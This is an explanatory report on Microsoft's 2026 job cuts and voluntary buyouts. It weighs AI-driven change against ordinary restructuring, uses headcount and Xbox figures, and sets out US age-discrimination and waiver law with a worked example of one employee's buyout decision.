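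The company has reasons to play down replacement too. Staff who think they are training their successors are unlikely to be enthusiastic about AI tools, and Microsoft still charges many customers per user, so it would rather they did not imagine having far fewer employees. Constantin reports that Nadella did not answer when the podcast's host, Gergely Orosz, asked him directly whether the exit offer was a prelude to layoffs. Nadella said the offer was mostly about giving people more control over their careers, and that he could not promise things would stay as they were.

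## The view that this is ordinary restructuring

Large companies regularly shrink weak businesses, move staff, and hire some people while laying off others. Microsoft was doing this long before it began building data centres for AI, so AI may explain little of what happened in 2026. The company grew very fast after 2019, often cuts jobs around the end of its fiscal year, and has kept hiring throughout. This view explains the cuts at Xbox and the small change in total headcount well. It is less convincing for the cuts in the commercial business, where sales were growing.

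### Phillips's argument

Joseph Phillips, a Seattle University economist, told John that any discussion of Microsoft's workforce planning had to start with its recent history. The company grew from about 144,000 employees in 2019 to about 228,000 in 2024. Phillips put the current figure at "closer to 220,000", which he considered not much different, even though Microsoft had announced about 20,000 layoffs since 2024. Without new hires, those layoffs would have reduced the workforce to about 208,000. He concluded that Microsoft had been hiring and laying people off at the same time, and did not see the exit offer as a plan for major downsizing.

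His figures cover slightly different periods, because the 20,000 includes the July 2026 layoffs and the latest headcount, 223,000, predates them. His argument still holds without the July layoffs. Microsoft laid off about 15,000 people between the June 2024 and June 2026 counts, but its headcount fell by only 5,000, so about 10,000 more people must have joined over those two years than left for other reasons.

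Phillips does not rule out a role for AI spending. According to *Microsoft Offers Voluntary Retirement to Thousands of Long-Serving US Employees*, he told MyNorthwest, a Seattle news site, in April that investors were "getting a little bit impatient" with Microsoft's AI spending. He also suggested, according to the same article, that the retirement offer could help offset that spending by shedding higher salaries. This is compatible with ordinary restructuring, since a company can replace expensive employees with cheaper ones and stay about the same size.

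### Headcount from June 2025 to June 2026

Microsoft had 228,000 employees in June 2025 and laid off about 9,000 in July, which would have left 219,000. In June 2026 it had 223,000, so about 4,000 more people joined during the year than left for other reasons. The retirees and the people laid off in July 2026 don't affect this net gain, because they left after the count. The net gain could be as high as 10,000, depending on how many of the people cut in May 2025 were still on the payroll that June. The two-year total doesn't have this uncertainty, because all the May departures fall between its two counts.

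Microsoft must have hired far more than 4,000 people, since it also had to replace those who resigned or retired. If 5% of its staff left voluntarily during the year, it would have needed about 15,000 new employees, including any who came with acquisitions. Microsoft does not publish the actual rate.

The annual counts also show which kinds of work shrank. The 2024 figures below are worked out from the changes that GeekWire (2025) reported.

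| Staff | June 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 86,000 | 89,000 | 89,000 | 0 |
| Product research and development | 81,000 | 80,000 | 77,000 | −3,000 |
| Sales and marketing | 45,000 | 44,000 | 43,000 | −1,000 |
| General administration | 16,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 | −1,000 |
| Total | 228,000 | 228,000 | 223,000 | −5,000 |

The US accounted for 4,000 of the 5,000 jobs lost in the last year, though only 55% of Microsoft's staff worked there. Sales and administration had also each shrunk by about 1,000 jobs the year before, which looks more like steady cuts than a sudden change.

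A 2% fall is modest for the industry in 2026. Oracle's workforce shrank by 21,000, or 13%, in its fiscal 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft reportedly plans thousands of layoffs* (2026).

However, any fall in headcount is unusual for Microsoft. This was its first annual decline since 2016, when it was winding down the phone business it had bought from Nokia (GeekWire, 2026). In fiscal 2026, by contrast, its revenue grew by $50 billion, the largest one-year increase in its history.

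Hood's language about efficiency does not explain why the workforce began to shrink. Fortune (2025) reported that she was already talking about "high-performing teams" and fewer managers in April 2025, but headcount that March was 2% higher than a year earlier. She used almost the same words in April 2026, when headcount was falling. CFO Dive (2026) reported that she also expected it to fall again in fiscal 2027. A single large round of layoffs could explain one annual fall, but a forecast of another suggests a change in policy.

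### Pandemic hiring

Microsoft's workforce grew 36% in the two years to June 2022, from 163,000 to 221,000. When the company announced 10,000 layoffs in January 2023, Joshua White, a finance professor at Vanderbilt University, told Fortune (2023) that much of the reason was "overexuberance in hiring". That explanation was plausible because the hiring boom had ended only seven months earlier.

Pandemic overhiring is a much less plausible explanation for 2026. Azhar argues that Microsoft has long since absorbed the 58,000 people it added during the boom. It has laid off about 25,000 people since 2023 and its headcount has barely grown in four years, while revenue per employee has risen by two-thirds. He adds that the exit offer is not aimed at pandemic recruits, since engineers who joined under Steve Ballmer, Nadella's predecessor, are just as eligible.

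The point about eligibility is weak evidence, because a company with too many employees doesn't have to get rid of the newest ones. The point is much stronger for the retirement offer, which excluded nearly all pandemic recruits. Someone who joined in mid-2020 had about six years' service, so they had to be about 64 to qualify. Some teams may still have had more people than they needed, but Microsoft publishes no figures that would show it.

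The 2023 layoffs also support the ordinary view, because the technology industry announced far more job cuts then, when AI tools could do much less. Technology companies announced 102,391 cuts in the first quarter of 2023, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited by CFO Dive. In the first quarter of 2026 they announced 52,050, about half as many, though 40% more than a year earlier.

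### Cuts around the end of the fiscal year

Microsoft often trims jobs near the end of its fiscal year in June, when it sets spending plans for the next one, according to Soni. The layoffs of July 2014, July 2025 and July 2026 fit this pattern. The retirement offer does too, since those who accepted it left in the first two days of fiscal 2027.

The exit offer does not fit the pattern of summer cuts, since employees who accept it will leave halfway through the fiscal year. The January 2023 layoffs did not fit that pattern either.

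The pattern is also better evidence of when Microsoft cuts jobs than of why. Executives setting a new budget have to decide how much to spend on staff and how much on computing. A round of layoffs in July is consistent with both routine reorganisation and a decision to hold down payroll because AI costs are rising.

### Xbox

Xbox is the clearest case of a business with problems of its own. Its revenue fell $1.7 billion, or 7%, in fiscal 2026, according to Microsoft's annual report. Hardware revenue fell 29% because the company sold fewer consoles. Revenue from games, subscriptions and other services fell 5%, partly because Microsoft's own games had sold well the year before.

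Microsoft also reported impairment charges on its games business for the quarters ending in December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. These charges mean it decided that some assets were worth less than the value in its accounts.

Sharma, the new head of Xbox, told staff in a June memo that Xbox's profit margin had fallen to 3%. Microsoft's overall operating margin was 47% in fiscal 2026. Sharma wrote that Xbox had spent more than $20 billion over five years on content, its platform and hardware subsidies, while annual revenue fell by nearly $500 million. Those figures exclude Activision Blizzard King, the games publisher Microsoft bought in 2023. "Going forward, this cannot continue," she wrote in the memo, which Soni quotes. Soni also cites a report by The Information that Microsoft was considering spinning Xbox off or making it a separate subsidiary.

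A business in this condition would probably have lost jobs even if Microsoft had never invested in AI. The share of the July round that this explains depends on how many of the 4,800 jobs were at Xbox. Endicott (2026) reports in *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, says AI is changing how work gets done* that "the vast majority" were in Xbox and gaming, though Coleman gave no breakdown. If three-quarters of the cuts were at Xbox, the rest of Microsoft lost only about 1,200 jobs in that round.

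Even Xbox's troubles have some connection to AI. Demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, and Soni reports that this forced Microsoft to raise console prices when console sales were already weak. Microsoft is one of the largest builders of those data centres, so its AI spending has probably made its own consoles slightly harder to sell, but that is very different from AI doing the work of game developers.

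### The commercial business and Frontier Company

Weak sales cannot explain the cuts in the commercial business. Microsoft does not report that business as a single unit, but revenue in the two divisions that contain most of it grew 16% and 30% in fiscal 2026. Enterprise and partner services grew 6%, mainly because of support contracts. That category includes consulting, one of the areas where Business Insider had said Microsoft would cut jobs.

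Microsoft's sales and marketing expenses rose 4%, partly because of investment in commercial sales, while the number of sales and marketing staff fell by about 1,000. The increase also reflected more advertising for Copilot, so it does not prove that Microsoft was spending more per salesperson.

Frontier Company, the $2.5 billion initiative to place engineers with customers, is a better explanation. GeekWire quotes Microsoft as saying that the initiative's staff come "primarily from Microsoft's existing engineering and forward-deployed teams". Forward-deployed engineers build systems for one customer instead of a product for everyone.

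Nadella gave investors two examples in July. Engineers worked with the drug company Novo Nordisk on an AI agent that helps analyse clinical data while meeting its compliance rules. They also helped LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's owner, add AI to a research tool for finance professionals. This work requires writing software and understanding the customer's business, so experience selling licences may not be enough. Microsoft could therefore have too many people in some commercial jobs and too few in others, though it has not said which commercial jobs it cut.

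These transfers make the headcount figures harder to interpret. Microsoft counts consulting staff under operations, so it may reclassify engineers from research and development to operations when they join Frontier Company. Reclassifying 3,000 engineers would shrink research and development by as much as it shrank in fiscal 2026, without anyone leaving. Some of the fiscal 2026 fall could have come from such moves, because Microsoft had already been testing the approach for a year.

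### How AI can change the mix of jobs

Phillips's argument and the headcount calculation are both about the size of the workforce. Suppose Microsoft laid off 9,000 people because AI had made their skills less useful and hired 9,000 others to build and sell AI systems. Its headcount would not change, but 9,000 people would still have lost their jobs because of AI.

Microsoft's operations headcount includes both data-centre workers and customer-support staff, so the total can hide changes in each group. It stayed at 89,000 in fiscal 2026, even though Microsoft added 88 data centres. The new sites may have needed few employees, or support teams may have shrunk as data-centre teams grew. Althoff's claim that AI had saved $500 million in call centres makes the second explanation more believable, but Microsoft doesn't publish the breakdown needed to confirm it.

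At the New York Times DealBook Summit on 18 November, Nadella described a change in the mix of jobs. He said an established company had to transform its work so that its existing labour "gets into this new configuration", according to KIRO 7's *Microsoft CEO explains why the company offered 60,000 employees buyouts* (2026). He said software engineering would thrive, but engineers would build a "software factory" that would then build the products. KIRO 7 reports that he tied the buyout offer to this transformation, though he said the offer's main purpose was to give employees a say in what they did next.

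AI can change which jobs a company needs by doing some of the work or by changing what customers want to buy. Frontier Company is mainly evidence of the second, because its engineers help other companies use AI. Microsoft would need them even if its own staff had saved no time by using AI.

Someone who sees the changes as ordinary restructuring could reply that technology companies always reorganise when their products change. In 2014, Microsoft cut thousands of jobs in its phone business while promising to keep hiring in areas it considered strategic. The comparison is fair, but the failure of Microsoft's phones was a cause of those cuts, just as AI is a cause of the changes in the commercial business, so the restructuring can be both routine for Microsoft and a response to AI.

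## Whether the buyouts were a free choice, and what they cost the company in experience

Microsoft relied on layoffs alone in 2025, but in 2026 it also offered voluntary retirement buyouts. Critics doubt how free the choice to leave was. Tech Brew wrote in April that the company's old guard was "being ushered out (or choosing to move elsewhere)". The choice seems to have been real for most eligible employees, since more than two-thirds of them refused the offer. It is much harder to tell how much useful experience Microsoft lost.

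### The case for buyouts

In *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026), employment lawyer Domenique Camacho Moran argues that a buyout supports good and loyal workers and spares them the shock of a layoff. The employer can cut jobs without telling anyone that their work is poor. Moran also sees less legal risk in a buyout because workers choose to leave, whereas in a layoff the employer has to evaluate each person's skills and performance, and anyone it picks can ask why.

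Moran's firm represents large employers, so this view of what is kind is partly the employer's. She also suggested a less generous motive, that Microsoft's employees were doing jobs it needed but "maybe at prices that are too high". Pay tends to rise with long service, so an offer that rewards long service also removes expensive employees.

The retirement offer rewarded service, giving many people near retirement better terms than a layoff would. OPB reports that Microsoft made it generous to encourage people to accept. By contrast, Microsoft told The Register, a technology news site, that it does not class the exit offer as a buyout because the offer pays no incentive beyond standard severance (MK, 2026, *Microsoft offers voluntary exit to 60,000 employees*).

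### Pressure on those who refuse

An employee who fears a layoff may accept an offer they would otherwise turn down. Windows Central's *Microsoft extends voluntary exit program to 60,000 employees* notes that large companies commonly offer voluntary exits before layoffs, and that Microsoft followed its April offer with layoffs in July. Kanchwala reports that Microsoft has said the exit offer is not a substitute for layoffs and has not ruled out more layoffs.

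Employees offered the spring buyout had to decide four weeks before the July layoffs, though they knew about the roughly 15,000 layoffs the previous year. Those deciding in the autumn knew about both sets of layoffs. If fear of a layoff were the main reason to accept, take-up should be higher in the autumn. Microsoft expects it to be far lower, although the autumn offer's weaker terms and younger recipients could hide some effect of fear.

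Some employees may have felt pushed to leave despite the high refusal rate in the spring. Microsoft has not published how many of the roughly 6,000 people who turned down the buyout lost their jobs in July. If it laid them off more often than similar colleagues, the criticism that the buyout was not a free choice would be much stronger.

Press coverage contains few first-hand accounts from employees. Directions on Microsoft (2026) wrote in the spring that some staff who handle customers' contracts were weighing the offer, though employees on sales incentive plans were ineligible.

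The other objection is about age. HCAMag points out that people have challenged age-plus-service formulas in the past as proxies for age discrimination. Microsoft's rule uses age directly, counting a year of age as much as a year of service, so a 60-year-old with ten years at the company qualified while a 45-year-old with 20 years did not.

The buyout gave older employees an extra option, and younger staff might reasonably complain that they didn't get it. But the eligibility rule would harm older employees if managers started to treat everyone eligible as someone who should leave, for instance by giving them less important work. No published account shows that this happened at Microsoft.

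### What US law allows

The *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967*, the main US law on the subject, forbids employers to dismiss workers aged 40 or over, or treat them worse in pay or conditions, because of their age. It covers practically everyone eligible for the retirement offer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act, publishes its text.

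The Age Discrimination in Employment Act makes an exception for a "voluntary early retirement incentive plan", provided the plan is consistent with the Act's purposes, which include promoting the employment of older people on the basis of ability. The exception does not let an employer force anyone to retire because of age, and an employer that relies on it in court has to prove that its plan is lawful. An age-plus-service rule can therefore be legal, but only if the retirements are voluntary.

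Employers usually also ask people who leave to sign a release, or waiver, of legal claims. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1990, sets minimum conditions for waiving age claims. The waiver must:

- use language the employee can understand, and name the age discrimination law;
- leave out claims that arise after signing;
- give the employee something of value they were not already owed;
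- advise them in writing to consult a lawyer.

When an employer makes the offer to a group, each person must have at least 45 days to consider the agreement, rather than the 21 days required for an individual offer. After signing, they have at least seven days to revoke it. The employer must also list the job titles and ages of everyone eligible, and the ages of people in the same job classification or unit who are not eligible. Such lists for the exit offer would reveal much of the team-by-team eligibility that Microsoft has not made public.

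Standard severance may well count as something of value here, even though Microsoft doesn't call it an incentive, because an employee who still has a job is not normally owed it. According to the EEOC's *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, a group programme generally exists when an employer offers more than one person extra money or benefits in return for a waiver.

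The same EEOC guidance gives an example much like Microsoft's sequence. A bank that has to cut 40 of its 200 tellers offers 50 of them six months' pay to resign. Thirty accept, and the bank then lays off ten more. The EEOC uses the example to explain its terms and does not suggest that the later layoffs make the resignations involuntary.

Fraud, undue influence or a seriously misleading statement can invalidate a waiver, but ordinary financial pressure usually can't. In one case the guidance cites, a woman who supported her grandchildren said that losing her job had left her no real choice but to sign, but the court held that this was not duress. The law can therefore treat a waiver as voluntary even when the employee felt forced to sign it.

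A defective waiver mainly hurts the employer, because the employee can bring an age discrimination claim without first returning the money paid for signing. A court may subtract that money from any award, so someone who received $15,000 for signing and then won $30,000 might get only a further $15,000.

### How long employees had to decide

The signing and revocation dates below come from Avier Advisors (2026) for the retirement offer and from Ingham's account of the firm's timeline for the exit offer.

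| | Retirement offer | Exit offer |
|---|---|---|
| Employees receive their terms | 7 May | 26 October |
| Last day to sign | 22 June | 9 December |
| Days between the two | 46 | 44, or 45 counting the first day |
| Time to revoke | 7 days | 7 days |

Halverson wrote that employees had a month to decide on the retirement offer. That month was for accepting the offer, and it ended on 8 June, 32 days after they got the details. They had two more weeks to sign the agreement containing the release. The legal minimum applies to the time employees have to consider that agreement.

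The exit offer's dates match the 45-day minimum only if 26 October counts as the first day. Press reports do not establish when each employee received the agreement or whether it allows more time, so the dates alone do not show a shortfall. Kanchwala's article links to another report whose web address gives staff in India a deadline of 1 December, 36 days after the announcement, but the US rules do not cover most employees there.

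People may sign before the 45 days are up, but the employer must not rush them by threatening to withdraw the offer or by giving better terms to those who sign early. Neither side can shorten the seven days people have to change their minds.

### One employee's decision

Consider HCAMag's example of a 52-year-old with 18 years' service, who just qualified for the retirement offer. Suppose this employee wants to keep working and is at level 64, on a salary of $200,000. Suppose also that:

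- $60,000 of stock vests each year, and health cover is worth $24,000 a year;
- a layoff would bring the same cash and stock as the retirement offer, but six months of free health cover instead of 12;
- after leaving, the employee earns nothing until they find a job that pays as well as the old one;
- the search takes equally long after a buyout or a layoff.

The retirement offer is then worth about $192,000, made up of $138,000 in cash, $24,000 in health cover and $30,000 in stock. A layoff package is worth about $180,000. Each month without a job costs nearly $24,000, so the retirement offer covers about eight months of unemployment.

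The table compares each outcome with keeping the job. The fourth column shows the probability of a layoff above which accepting the buyout is the better choice. The last column shows the same threshold if a later layoff pays only half the cash.

| Job search | Accept the offer | Refuse, then lose the job | Layoff chance needed | With half the layoff cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | +$50,000 | +$38,000 | None | None |
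| 9 months | −$21,000 | −$33,000 | 63% | 20% |
| 12 months | −$92,000 | −$104,000 | 88% | 53% |

Microsoft's layoffs in 2025 cut about 7% of its staff. The July 2026 round cut 2.1%, and MK reports that 3,200 of those 4,800 jobs were at Xbox, so the rate in the rest of the company was under 1%. Unless this employee had a specific reason to expect a layoff, the risk was far too small to justify leaving without a good prospect of another job, and the length of the job search mattered much more.

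The sums leave out tax, bonuses, changes in the share price and the option to pay for further health cover. They also leave out the salary the employee would earn before a later layoff, which is another reason to refuse. A reason to accept is that a layoff could make the next job harder to find. *Layoffs and Lemons* (Gibbons and Katz, 1991) found that laid-off US workers earned less afterwards than those whose plants had closed. Its explanation was that employers take a layoff as a sign of a weaker worker, whereas everyone loses their job in a closure. If a layoff lengthened a nine-month search to 12 months, the chance of layoff needed to justify accepting the buyout would fall from 63% to 20%.

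The exit offer matches standard severance, so the risk of a layoff drops out of the sum unless those terms change. The employee should accept only if the package is worth more than the cost of the job search. For someone with the same pay but five years' service, the package comes to about $80,000, or between three and four months of searching. This assumes six months each of health cover and stock vesting. (MK reports that vesting lasts six or 12 months depending on service, where Avier Advisors gives 12 for everyone.)

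### Who leaves first

By the same arithmetic, the buyout is a better deal for people who can find another job quickly or already planned to leave. Moran named a similar mix to Munis: employees who want a change, poor performers who fear dismissal, and people who think they can get another good job. Microsoft loses little when the second group leaves, but the third may include some of its best people.

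When Google offered buyouts in 2025, it tried to influence who accepted. Nick Fox, a senior vice-president, told staff who were performing well and excited about their work that he really hoped they would not accept. He recommended the offer to people who were struggling to meet expectations. Microsoft told its staff in October that performance did not affect eligibility. This avoids labelling those who leave as weak performers but gives the company less control over who goes.

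The exit offer's terms could make this worse at senior levels. MK reports that employees at level 68 get a standard 12 months' salary, while those at level 67 and below get at most 39 weeks' salary. If the 12 months does not depend on length of service, a recently hired senior manager with another job lined up could collect a full year's pay.

### Lost experience

Studies of other workplaces have found conflicting effects when experienced people leave. *Early Retirement Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim, 2014) examines an offer that led many experienced Illinois teachers to retire in the 1990s. Test scores did not fall afterwards, and they probably rose. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examines the unexpected deaths of 112 leading scientists. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

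Neither case is very close to Microsoft's. A new teacher starts with a new class, but an engineer who takes over an old part of Windows inherits thousands of earlier decisions. The scientists were exceptional and had no chance to hand over their work. Microsoft's loss probably depends on how many of those who left were the only people who understood a particular system, and the company has published nothing on that.

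HCAMag suggests that long-serving employees' knowledge protects their jobs less now that AI can process decades of documents in seconds. That is true of written knowledge. An AI system can find the design document for a feature, but it can't recover why the team rejected an alternative if nobody wrote the reason down. HCAMag gives no evidence that Microsoft has replaced its veterans' knowledge with AI.

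The retirement offer left some time for handing over work. Managers learned the details on 7 May, and people who accepted on the last possible day still had about three weeks of work left. The exit offer allows less time. Someone who signs on 9 December can withdraw until 16 December and leaves on 31 December, so only about two weeks, including Christmas, remain once the decision is final. Because of the two-year bar, Microsoft can't easily correct a mistake by hiring that person back.

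Microsoft protected itself more against losing experienced staff in its October exit offer, which let heads of organisations keep their teams out. Security reportedly stayed out. The published terms of the retirement offer mention no such choice, so a team could lose several veterans at once, even if its manager couldn't spare them.

Directions on Microsoft described customers waiting for replies and contract changes from a sales organisation that might be demoralised and understaffed. It published this before anyone had left under the retirement offer, so those departures cannot have caused the delays. But if the sales staff were already stretched, losing experienced colleagues in July would have made the delays worse.
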